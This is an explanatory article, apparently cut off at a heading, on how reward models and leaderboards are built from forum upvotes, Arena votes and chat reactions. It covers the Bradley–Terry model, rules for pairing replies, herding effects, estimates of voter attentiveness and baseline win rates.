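# Reward models trained on platform preference data, and how well they track what users prefer

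## What do reward models, votes and win rates stand for?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher the more people would prefer that answer. Developers train reward models on records of human choices, then use them in place of people to train chatbots and to compare new versions before release. Many of these records come from online platforms: upvotes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, blind votes on the comparison site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), and the hearts and thumbs that people leave in chat products. Arena also uses its votes to calculate win rates, the share of comparisons each chatbot wins, and to rank chatbots publicly.

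In an invented example, a user asks why their rice always comes out mushy. Answer A is two sentences long and recommends one and a half cups of water per cup of long-grain rice, then ten minutes off the heat with the lid on. Answer B begins by saying that this happens to everyone, gives eight tips under bold headings and ends by cheerfully wishing the user a good dinner. Seven of the tips are sound, but the eighth is to stir the pot often while it simmers, which releases starch and makes the rice gluier. The user reads both answers and picks B.

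### Score, vote, preference and help

Four things about answer B are easy to confuse. The reward model gives it a score, say 2.0 against 1.2 for answer A. The user votes for it with a click seconds after reading. The user's lasting preference is the answer they would still choose next week, after trying the advice. The answer's helpfulness is how much it helped the user, which here means whether the rice improved. The score and the vote favour B, but A was more helpful, and the user's preference may well move from B to A over dinner.

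Even careful researchers blur the difference between a measure and what it stands for. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a reward model on heart reactions to its chatbot. They say early on that hearts are a practical proxy for users' true satisfaction, which they do not claim to optimise. Later they write of a chatbot that "improves user satisfaction as measured by love reactions", which a reader in a hurry will take to mean that satisfaction itself improved.

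A vote depends on the answers, the voter's standards and how closely the voter reads. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives a simple model of voting on Arena, where voters can also reject both answers. The voter perceives qualities q_A and q_B in the two answers and has a minimum acceptable quality, r. If both answers fall below r, the voter rejects both. Otherwise the voter picks the one with the higher perceived quality. Perceived quality depends on how closely the voter looks, so q_B is higher for a user who skims past the stirring tip than for one who cooks a lot. A winning vote is also weak evidence that the answer is correct. Nathan Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two, and that both may be wrong.

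Chen and colleagues show that voters can judge the same models differently over time. They analyzed 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. The share also rose within the same voter over time, although the researchers could identify voters only by network address. When voters chose a winner, however, the stronger model's share of those choices showed no trend in 2024. So voters' standards for a good enough answer changed, while their relative preferences stayed fairly stable. The models on the site also improved a great deal over the period, and a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes only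 went from 19.4% to 20.6%, so that share alone would not have reflected the improvement.

That evidence is about crowds and pairs of models. It doesn't show whether one person would choose the same answer if shown the same pair a month later, and there are reasons to doubt it. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert notes that people's preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the choice is framed. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that a choice and a preference are different things. Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy at predicting choices "a proxy for a proxy", since developers ultimately want a better chatbot.

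### Why developers want a stand-in for people

People judge answers much more slowly than a chatbot produces them in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues paid contractors to compare video clips one or two seconds long, and a typical comparison took three to five seconds. Reading two answers about rice takes longer. Han and colleagues trained a chatbot in one to two days, over about 10,000 steps with a batch of 128 at each step, so it produced at least about 1.28 million answers. At the contractors' pace, people would need roughly 1,100 to 1,800 hours to judge that many.

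Preference data is also expensive. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, and expects the buyer to discard much of the early batches.

A reward model can score as many answers as a developer has computing power for. Developers use these scores as a training signal. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also use reward models to evaluate chatbots. Han and colleagues ran a fixed set of 10,000 prompts through each candidate chatbot and averaged the scores to predict whether users would react better or worse to it than to the current version. Developers can also use a reward model to choose among finished answers. For example, the chatbot writes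 sixteen replies to the rice question and the user receives the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that covers more than 100 reward models, relates their test results to both this kind of selection and training. It finds that the best reward model for RLHF depends on the developer's training setup, so a reward model that evaluates answers well may not be a good training signal.

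Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that scoring outputs for training and scoring them for evaluation are so similar that researchers in the two fields are duplicating each other's work. Citations between the fields made up less than 10% of the total in his sample. He tested CometKiwi, a small three-year-old metric for judging translations, on hard cases from a benchmark for reward models. For English to Chinese, it picked the translation that human raters had scored higher 86% of the time, against 80% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. For Chinese to English, it did so only 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o, so the overlap between the two uses is only partial. Gehrmann ties one reason for keeping them separate in practice to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. After a developer has trained a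 chatbot to raise a score, a high value of that score is poor evidence that the chatbot is good.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two groups that in 2011 independently proposed learning goals from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues fitted a neural network to such comparisons and used it to train systems that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games, with human feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. Other researchers then applied the approach to text, first for summaries. They began using platform votes because careful human labels were scarce. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) first trained their models on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia's edit history,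 then on purpose-made datasets of thousands or tens of thousands of pairs.

### Where the votes come from

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred. Platforms produce this mark in quite different ways.

Community votes are the upvotes and downvotes that readers leave on a forum. On Reddit, readers see a thread of human-written comments with their current scores, and older comments have had longer to collect votes. The rice question would fit askculinary, a cooking forum that supplies about 50,000 of the 385,000 pairs in the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (2023), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues drew from Reddit for training reward models. They intend the label to reflect helpfulness, but they warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one and that the votes are not independent.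 A high visible score attracts more upvotes, so a thousand upvotes on a comment are weaker evidence than a thousand separate opinions.

Forums' voting instructions are vaguer than they look. Stack Overflow, the programming site, tells members that an upvote signals a post is interesting, well-researched and useful. Reddit asks users to upvote what contributes to the discussion and not to downvote something just because they dislike it, but users do not necessarily follow this guidance. Lu (2026), in *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, showed 180 people a piece of advice about a family conflict on a Reddit-like page and let them vote. Voters then chose their reasons from a list that included agreeing with the advice, liking it, finding it valuable and wanting it to be more visible. Lu concludes that one upvote button covers many graded meanings, several of which the site's creators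 never intended. The study used a single scenario on a mock-up page, so it is weak evidence about Reddit as a whole, but it is enough to cast doubt on treating "upvoted" as equivalent to "helpful".

Arena votes come from unpaid visitors who judge answers to their own prompts. LMArena, as the company was then called, told visitors there was no pressure to vote if they were unsure. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose comparisons because strangers will not share a grading scale. One person might give an answer seven out of ten and another might give it nine, but both can say which of two answers they prefer.

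In a comparison on the site, which Arena calls a battle, the visitor types the rice question and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The site draws new and top-rated models more often than others. The visitor can vote at once or continue the conversation with both models until one seems better, and then presses one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right one is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that point do not count towards the ranking. The site then draws new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Chiang and colleagues also removed conversations in which a model's or company's name appeared, because such names can tell the voter which model is answering.

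All this protects the vote from brand loyalty but does less to connect it with results. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to choose the answer that best fits their needs, but a voter with the rice question can only really find that out by cooking. Conversations in the early data averaged 1.3 turns, so most voters voted after seeing only the first pair of answers. Arena passes some of the feedback to model developers, so the same votes can be used both to rank chatbots and to train them.

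Live reactions are the feedback that people leave inside a chat product during normal use. The product usually shows only one answer and doesn't ask the user to judge it. In Meta's chatbot, users can press and hold on a message and choose a heart, and Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of messages receive one. The hearts are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users bond with the chatbot, and users often leave one as a friendly way to end a chat. To build training data, Han and colleagues labelled a message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not, so a good answer that the user acted on without reacting to it counts as a 0. Some products occasionally show two answers and ask the user to choose, as ChatGPT has done. This is closer to an arena vote, though the user is there to get something done.

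### One formula for answers and for systems

To get from choices to numbers, both reward models and leaderboards commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each side of a comparison a score s and sets the probability that A wins to

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of zero gives 0.5, a large positive difference gives a value close to 1, and a large negative difference gives a value close to 0. If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 2.0, the difference is −0.8, and σ(−0.8) is about 0.31. The reward model in effect predicts that 31 people in 100 would choose A, the short answer, and 69 would choose B, the long one.

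The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves it unchanged, so a score of 2.0 is neither good nor bad in itself, and the formula cannot represent the threshold r below which a voter would reject both answers. It also places all answers on a single scale, so if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. The plain formula doesn't account for mistakes either. It predicts a near-certain choice when the gap is big enough, but people misclick and lose attention even when one answer is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the judge chooses at random 10% of the time.

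In a reward model, s is the score of one answer to one prompt. A neural network trained on preference pairs computes it from the text, so it can score answers that no person has judged. On a leaderboard, s is the rating of a whole system, which Arena estimates from all of that system's battles. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall ranking in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026 with 1527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1520, a gap within the margin of error. Such a rating combines results from every kind of prompt that visitors bring, so the higher-rated system can easily give the worse answer about rice.

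## How are community votes turned into a reward model?

A forum thread has a question, some replies and a vote count for each reply, but no preference pairs. Before training a reward model on such threads, a developer has to decide which replies to pair and which reply in each pair to mark as preferred. Developers have made these choices differently, and two published rules can give the same two replies opposite labels.

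### From vote counts to pairs

Any dataset that simply marks the higher-scoring reply as preferred has an exposure problem, because scores depend partly on how many people saw each reply. Suppose someone posts the rice question on a cooking forum at noon. A reply posted five minutes later ends up with 40 points, and a better reply posted that evening ends up with 25, partly because most of the thread's readers had already left.

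The Stanford dataset (SHP) avoids it by using only pairs in which the timing favoured the loser. Ethayarajh and colleagues mark a comment as preferred only if it arrived later than the other one and still scored higher. They would leave out the pair above, because 40 points against 25 could come from quality or from a head start of several hours. If the evening reply had reached 50 points, they would keep the pair, since that reply won with less time to collect votes. (One line of the dataset's documentation states the rule backwards, but the introduction and the description of the data fields both have the preferred comment coming later.)

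The rule is clever, but it skews the data. The first comment in a thread can only be the losing side of a pair, however good it is, and the last can only be the winning side. A reward model could therefore learn to favour whatever late comments have in common, such as corrections of earlier comments. The rule also corrects only for time. A late comment that gets a few quick votes can still climb to the top of the page, where many more people will see it.

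*SHP-2*, the enlarged version of the dataset, has 4.8 million pairs from 70 Reddit forums and 59 Stack Exchange sites. Its documentation includes a pair that shows how arbitrary the timing rule can be. A user with ten pounds of raspberries asks how to take them apart down to the seeds. The preferred comment, which suggests an enzyme, has 340 points and was posted two seconds after the other, which has 166. Two seconds make no difference to exposure, but the dataset would have left the pair out if the comments had been posted in the opposite order.

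Ethayarajh and colleagues also filtered the original Reddit data in other ways. They chose 18 forums with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions and value helpful replies. They required a score of at least 10 for the post and 2 for each comment, and they excluded edited posts and comments by moderators or by the person who asked. They took at most 50 comments from each post, but 50 comments can form up to 1,225 pairs, so a few busy threads could still supply a large part of the training data.

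On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* combines votes and acceptance in one score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote count gets −1. Because of the logarithm, the score rises by one each time the votes roughly double. Askell and colleagues drew two answers with different scores from each question and skipped questions that had no such pair. For example, a question might have one answer with 14 upvotes and another with 6 upvotes that the asker accepted. The first scores 4, because log₂(15) is 3.91 before rounding. The second gets 3 for its votes, because log₂(7) is 2.81, and acceptance brings it to 4. The scores are equal, so the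 pair is unusable, although one answer has more than twice as many votes. Every count from 11 to 21 upvotes gives 4 after rounding, while one upvote and two upvotes give different scores.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, used a simpler rule for about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. It subtracted downvotes from upvotes, counted acceptance as one extra upvote, and paired replies whose totals differed. The two rules compare as follows when there are no downvotes.

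| First answer | Second answer | Logarithmic score (2021) | Net votes (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 upvotes | 6 upvotes, accepted | 4 and 4: no pair | 14 and 7: first preferred |
| 10 upvotes | 6 upvotes, accepted | 3 and 4: second preferred | 10 and 7: first preferred |
| 20 upvotes | 12 upvotes | 4 and 4: no pair | 20 and 12: first preferred |
| 2 upvotes | 1 upvote | 2 and 1: first preferred | 2 and 1: first preferred |

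In the second row, the rules favor different answers. The logarithmic score gives the asker's acceptance as much weight as a doubling of the votes, whereas net votes counts the asker as one more voter. The extra weight may be justified because the asker is the one person who certainly needed the answer and may have tried it, but the voters may know the subject better.

Neither rule corrects for time. Askell and colleagues did not correct for it either when they made 1.1 million pairs from Reddit by marking the comment with more upvotes as the better one. Wang and colleagues found that most Stack Exchange posts have only one reply and that many replies have no upvotes. The threads that yield pairs are therefore the busier ones.

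### Why upvotes are noisy labels

Even with equal exposure, the labels would be noisy because people upvote for many reasons. A one-line joke about buying a rice cooker can easily outscore a careful explanation of water ratios. Norms also differ between forums. AskHistorians has strict moderators and expects citations, so voters there partly reward good sourcing, while most comments elsewhere in the Stanford data cite nothing. In the raspberry pair, the losing comment has 166 points even though it explains how raspberry stains fade from a dress, which doesn't answer the question as posted.

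A high visible score also attracts further votes, but this herding is hard to demonstrate by watching a forum alone. In the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), the statistician Sean Taylor, who co-wrote the paper, explains that a comment with a high score may keep collecting votes simply because it is good. Researchers have to change some scores at random to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the comment's quality.

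In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site that works much like Reddit. Over five months, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Some comments received a fake upvote when they were posted, others a fake downvote, and a control group neither (*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*). The next person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to rate it favourably than the next person to see an untreated comment, and comments with fake upvotes ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. The fake downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more downvotes, but also extra upvotes from users who seemed to be correcting them.

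A fake vote might influence later voting by drawing more voters to a comment or by changing what they think of it. Taylor reports that comments with fake votes attracted more votes. The researchers found little sign that the fake votes drew a different kind of voter, such as people who upvote everything. Because the same groups of users gave a larger share of upvotes, the researchers concluded that changed opinions explain at least a significant part of the effect.

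One early vote can flip a training label. If it raises a comment's final score by 25%, a comment that would have ended at 16 points ends at 20 and overtakes a rival at 18. The timing rule doesn't prevent this, because the comment that got the early vote may be the one posted later. The harm to a reward model depends on which comments get the early votes. If the votes fall at random, the model can't learn a pattern from them, because its only input is the text, and their effects mostly cancel out over millions of pairs. The harm is greater if jokes and confident one-liners tend to get the early votes, because herding then magnifies their advantage and the model will learn from the text to favor them.

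It is unclear how far the 25% figure applies to the forums that supply training data. The researchers could not name the site they studied for legal reasons. MIT News reports that upvotes snowballed in politics, culture and society, and business, but not in economics, IT, general news or a category called "fun". Programming threads on Stack Overflow may well resemble the IT stories more than the political ones. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes an experiment on Reddit itself by Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger, who randomly upvoted, downvoted or left alone 93,019 new posts and checked the scores four days later. A single vote had a large effect on the final score. However, the experiment did not test comments, which reward models learn from.

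### Fitting the scores

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained to predict text. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into a single numerical score. Askell and colleagues got better accuracy by adding a special marker at the end of the text and reading the score there. They suspect that without a marker the network also has to predict whether the text is finished.

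For each preference pair, the network scores the question with the preferred reply and then the question with the other reply. Call the scores r_w for the winner and r_l for the loser. The Bradley–Terry model turns their difference into the probability that people prefer the winner, and training minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l),

where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the preferred reply scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is −log(0.69), or 0.37. If the reward model had scored them the other way round, it would have given the true winner a probability of only 0.31, and the loss would have been 1.17. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69.

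The size of each correction depends on how wrong the prediction was. In the example, the loss changes at a rate of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 with each score, so training raises 1.2 and lowers 0.4 by equal amounts. If the scores were reversed, the rate would be 0.69 and the correction more than twice as large. If training could change the scores directly, a step of size 0.5 would move them to about 1.36 and 0.25, raising the predicted probability to 0.75 and lowering the loss to 0.28. Training actually adjusts the network's weights, which are used to score every reply, so a step on one pair also changes the scores of other replies. This is how a reward model learns to score replies that nobody has voted on.

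The loss also works with contradictory votes. Suppose voters compare a hundred very similar pairs of replies and prefer one kind of reply in 69 of them. No pair of scores can match every vote, but the average loss is lowest when the preferred kind scores 0.8 higher, which predicts the 69 to 31 split. Random votes move the split towards 50 to 50 and so bring the scores closer together. This makes the reward model's predictions less confident, but the model can still rank the replies correctly.

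The loss uses the direction of each pair and ignores the vote counts, so 15 votes against 14 count as much as 500 against 1. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, used a different loss that takes the counts into account:

L = max(0, λ − (r_w − r_l)), where λ = log₁₀(winner's votes / loser's votes).

Here λ is a target for the gap between the two scores. In the raspberry pair, 340 points against 166 would give a target of 0.31. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 differ by 0.8, which exceeds the target, so this loss is zero and the pair doesn't change the model. The Bradley–Terry loss would be 0.37 and would keep pushing the scores apart.

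Both losses depend only on score differences within a prompt, so a developer could add 5 to the score of every reply about rice and subtract 3 from every reply about tenancy law without changing the loss on any training pair. More generally, the scores r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) fit the data equally well, where x is the prompt, y is the reply and c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. A score of 2.0 for a rice reply and 1.0 for a legal reply does not show that the rice reply is better, because the training data contains no comparison between them.

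This matters less when developers compare replies to the same prompt. When a reward model picks the best of sixteen replies to the rice question, c(x) is the same for all sixteen. Wang and colleagues' training method for chatbots also removes c(x), because it subtracts the average score of a group of replies to the same prompt. But c(x) causes problems when a developer compares average scores across different sets of prompts, or discards every reply that scores below a fixed number.

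A reward model can fit many forum pairs without learning much about quality, because longer replies tend to get more votes on Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues split their held-out pairs by whether the preferred reply was longer or shorter. Very early in training, the reward model picked the preferred reply in 82% of pairs where it was longer but only 57% where it was shorter. With more data, accuracy stayed about the same when the longer reply was preferred and rose slowly when the shorter one was. The model had learned to favor length first and spent most of its training on the exceptions, so a small forum dataset may run out before the model learns them.

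A reward model may also memorise popular comments instead of learning what makes them popular, because the same comment can appear in dozens of pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend fewer passes through the data and a limit on the number of pairs from each post. Wang and colleagues used each pair only once.

### Forum votes as preparation

In 2021, Askell and colleagues used forum votes only in a middle stage of training, which they called preference model pre-training. They then trained the network on a small dataset for the task they cared about. The votes were therefore not the final standard, and the network only had to learn something useful from them about comparing texts.

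The middle stage helped most when data for the final task was scarce. With 500 pairs, it clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) but did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still improved, but by less. The final tasks included choosing the better of two summaries, picking sensible endings to short descriptions, and several sets of moral judgements. Only the summary task had people compare pieces of writing as they would compare a chatbot's answers, so the study is weaker evidence about chatbots than its title suggests.

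Two findings suggest that the forum rankings themselves did not transfer very well. First, training on the preference loss alone gave poor results, often worse than skipping the middle stage. It worked once the researchers also trained the network to write the preferred text, and they suspect that the preference loss alone had taught it trivial features such as length. Second, results improved when they replaced each ranked pair with two simpler tasks, in which the network had to score the label "good" above "bad" for the better text and "bad" above "good" for the worse text. This raised accuracy on the final tasks by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They think a detailed ranking of forum posts interferes with learning a final task that ranks things differently. In an artificial test with ranked symbols, pre-training on a badly scrambled ranking was worse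 than no pre-training.

WorldPM repeated the approach on a much larger scale in 2025, with models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. More forum data made the reward models steadily better at spotting replies with planted errors or off-topic content. The largest model also got better at recognising correct answers in mathematics and code, while the smallest did not improve on any test of correctness. More data did not bring the models closer to the judgements of arena voters, trained annotators or GPT-4. Wang and colleagues partly attribute this to different tastes in length and formatting.

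As in 2021, training on forum votes first helped less when there was more annotator data, so it is most useful to developers who can't afford many annotators. After fine-tuning on about 7,000 expert comparisons, a 72-billion-parameter model picked the correct code in 69.3% of pairs if it had first trained on forum votes, and in 60.8% if it had not. With about 800,000 comparisons, the figures were 73.5% and 72.2%.

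### Which votes to trust

In 2023, Ethayarajh and colleagues released the SteamSHP reward models, trained on their Reddit pairs and on judgements of chatbot answers that Anthropic had collected. The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, reached a pairwise accuracy of 72.8% on the test data, and the smaller one, with 780 million, reached 72.0%. Having nearly four times as many parameters improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, which would make sense if many of the remaining errors came from votes that nobody could predict from the text.

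Accuracy varies a lot between pairs with nearly equal scores and pairs with a clear winner, so Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend reporting it by score ratio (the winner's score divided by the loser's) rather than as a single figure. They demonstrated this with a model trained only on the cooking forum. When they limited its training data to pairs with a ratio of at least 2 and took no more than five pairs from each post, it became more accurate on test pairs with ratios below 3.5, with no real loss on the others. Because the experiment changed two things at once, the limit of five pairs may explain some of the improvement.

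Wang and colleagues came to a different conclusion on Stack Exchange. They trained separate models on pairs that differed by 1 or 2 votes, 3 to 5, 6 to 10, and 11 or more, and found similar results. On RewardBench, a set of chatbot answer pairs with a known better answer, the model trained on the closest votes reached 79.9% accuracy and the others reached 84% to 86%. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, the closest votes did best, with 75.2% against 71.1% for the widest margins. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead tested how well a model predicts which answer gets more votes on the same forum, and they measured margins as ratios rather than differences. Wang's closest group includes both 2 votes against 1, a ratio of 2, and 102 against 100, which is almost a tie. Filtering by margin is a sensible precaution for predicting a forum's own votes, but the evidence that it helps a model identify better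 chatbot answers is mixed.

The choice of forum made a clearer difference. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and it scored 84.4% on RewardBench with Stack Exchange data, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. Training only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site gave 83.3%, so narrowing the range of subjects made little difference. The Stanford researchers' warning that a model trained on cooking votes will predict car-repair votes poorly can still be true, because a model may learn to recognise careful answers in general without learning what a particular forum's users prefer.

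Wang and colleagues also tried to clean the data with an existing reward model, removing every pair where its ranking differed from the voters'. This raised the Quora result from 69.0% to 85.4% but the Stack Exchange result only from 84.4% to 84.9%. They then trained models on pairs the filter had rejected, and these models scored far below 50%. One scored 20.3% on RewardBench, so choosing the opposite of its answer would have been right about 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues concluded that developers should treat contradictory forum votes as real differences in preference, not noise.

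The experiment cannot support that conclusion. If the voters had all flipped coins, the filter would still keep the pairs where the coin matched the existing reward model's ranking and reject the rest. A model trained on the rejected pairs would learn the reverse of that ranking, and would score well below 50% if the existing reward model was any good. Coin flips and sincere disagreement would therefore produce the same result. The researchers' other conclusion, that a filter of this kind teaches the new reward model to copy the old one's rankings, is sounder. A developer who uses such a filter is no longer learning purely from the community.

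### What forum votes leave out

Votes can only compare replies that people posted. Forums contain few completely off-topic answers, and before chatbots became common they contained no machine-written ones. In 2023, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft tried to fill these gaps. They collected 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, each with at least one pair of answers in which one had 30% more upvotes than the other. They then added pairs of their own, built so that one answer should be better on a stated principle, which they called an axiom.

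For relevance, the researchers paired an answer to the question with a popular answer to a similar but different question. Both answers were popular with voters, so a reward model could not identify the right one by length or polish. For grounding in evidence, they had ChatGPT answer once with relevant search results and once without, and labeled the first answer as better. Another set compared answers based on relevant documents with answers based on irrelevant ones. For truthfulness, they had a language model break a sound answer into claims, make each one false but believable, and recombine them. For thoroughness, they had it merge the two most popular answers and labeled the result as better than answers with fewer votes. Human annotators checked the constructed pairs, and the researchers dropped those where annotators agreed with the intended label less than 70% of the time.

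They then tested the reward models on answers by GPT-4, ChatGPT and other systems to 500 difficult research questions, with at least three people judging each pair. The model trained only on upvotes agreed with the majority 38.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When people compared GPT-4 with ChatGPT, they preferred GPT-4 in 94% of cases, but the upvote model agreed with them only 28% of the time. Adding the relevance pairs lowered overall agreement to 34.2%. Agreement rose sharply, to 56.5%, with the first pairs written by ChatGPT, and reached 66.8% with all the constructed pairs, compared with 65.4% for GPT-4 as a judge. The lead is thin, since GPT-4 could declare ties and did so on 8.9% of pairs, but the reward model has only about 220 million parameters.

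The worse-than-chance result probably has more to do with unfamiliar text than with upvotes themselves. The upvote model had been trained only on answers written by people, and it gave low scores to chatbot answers that people liked. In WorldPM, a newer and much larger language model trained on Stack Exchange votes alone rated chatbot answers fairly well. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Rosset and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter reward model that other developers had trained on Stack Exchange. On about 17,600 pairs of machine-written answers, it picked the one people preferred only 56.1% of the time. The newer model may have been trained on a lot of chatbot text before it was trained on votes.

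### Estimating how carefully users vote

Developers can avoid the mismatch between forum posts and chatbot answers by asking users of a chat product to choose between two answers. These users wrote the prompt and know what they need, but they may click at random to get on with their work. Companies check paid annotators with test questions or by repeating questions, but they can't easily do this with users who came for help with their own tasks.

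Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose estimating each user's attentiveness from their votes. The product takes its two answers from different models, one of them known to be stronger. Careful users should choose the stronger model more often, while users who click at random should choose each about half the time. In their formula,

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

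μ is the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a user with an η of 0.5 does so 62% of the time, and a random clicker 50%. Over 50 votes, the attentive user would choose it about 37 times. A random clicker would do that less than once in a thousand tries.

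The company cannot observe η, so Cai and Li estimate it. They start with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users and combine it with each user's votes to estimate that user's η. They then revise the guess to fit these estimates and repeat both steps until the estimates stabilize. However, η and μ cannot be separated using votes alone. A careful user with a μ of 0.6 and a careless one with an η of 0.2 and a μ of 1 would both choose the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is the same for everyone and that the company has measured it, for example by having experts label a few dozen comparisons.

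The study tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each. The careful votes came from an existing reward model, and the rest were random. The study then trained a chatbot directly on the votes, without fitting a new reward model. In one test, the trained chatbot had a win rate of 58% against its original version when all the votes were used, and 64% when only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive were kept. The gain from filtering depended on the gap between the two models that produced the answers. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference and the win rate stayed at 59%.

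These tests used simulated votes, and real people can break the assumptions in ways that the simulation could not. Someone who asks easy questions may get two equally good answers each time, choose carefully between them and still look like a random clicker. A careful reader who likes the weaker model's plainer style would look careless too, and the filter would remove the votes that record this unusual preference. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, which might help with the easy questions. The method also leaves users worse off, because one of the two answers has to come from a noticeably weaker model.

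## How do pairwise win rates rank systems?

Cai and Li's filter works only if the company already knows which of its two models is stronger. Developers usually find out by giving both models the same prompts and counting how often each one's answer wins. With more than two systems, a developer can compare each with a fixed baseline or compare every pair. For 22 systems, using one of them as the baseline requires 21 pairings, while comparing every pair requires 231.

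### Win rates against a baseline

AlpacaEval is a widely used test that compares systems with a baseline. As *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes it, the tested system and the baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. For each instruction, an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to choose the better of two answers), also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives a probability that the tested system's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a system that gets 0.55 on every instruction has about the same win rate, 55%, as one that gets near 1 on 55% of the instructions and near 0 on the rest.

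Arena-Hard-Auto applies the same design to harder prompts. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how language models were used to pick 500 challenging prompts from large crowdsourced collections, including Arena's. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 and gives it one of five grades.

Researchers also report win rates to show that their training worked. For example, *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) uses AlpacaEval to compare trained models with either GPT-4 or the model they started from. A win rate over the starting model shows fairly directly whether the judge prefers the trained version. It is much less useful for comparing two papers' results, because beating a weak starting model 70% of the time may be easier than beating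 a strong one 55% of the time.

If two systems have faced the same baseline, the Bradley–Terry model estimates how often one would beat the other. Suppose system A beats the baseline 70% of the time and B beats it 60% of the time. A's odds are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 and B's are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Under the model, the odds of A beating B are the ratio of the two, 2.33/1.5 = 1.56, which is a win rate of 61%.

Subtracting one win rate from another can be misleading, especially near 100%. AlpacaEval's first leaderboard used an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the baseline and listed GPT-4 at 95.3% and Anthropic's Claude at 88.4%. The difference is 6.9 points, but these scores imply that GPT-4 would beat Claude 73% of the time. If the two had scored 56.9% and 50%, the same difference would have implied a win rate of only 57%. The baseline had also become too weak to be useful. GPT-4 lost to it on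 the equivalent of 38 out of 805 prompts, so any better system could only have shown its advantage on those 38.

### What a baseline can distinguish

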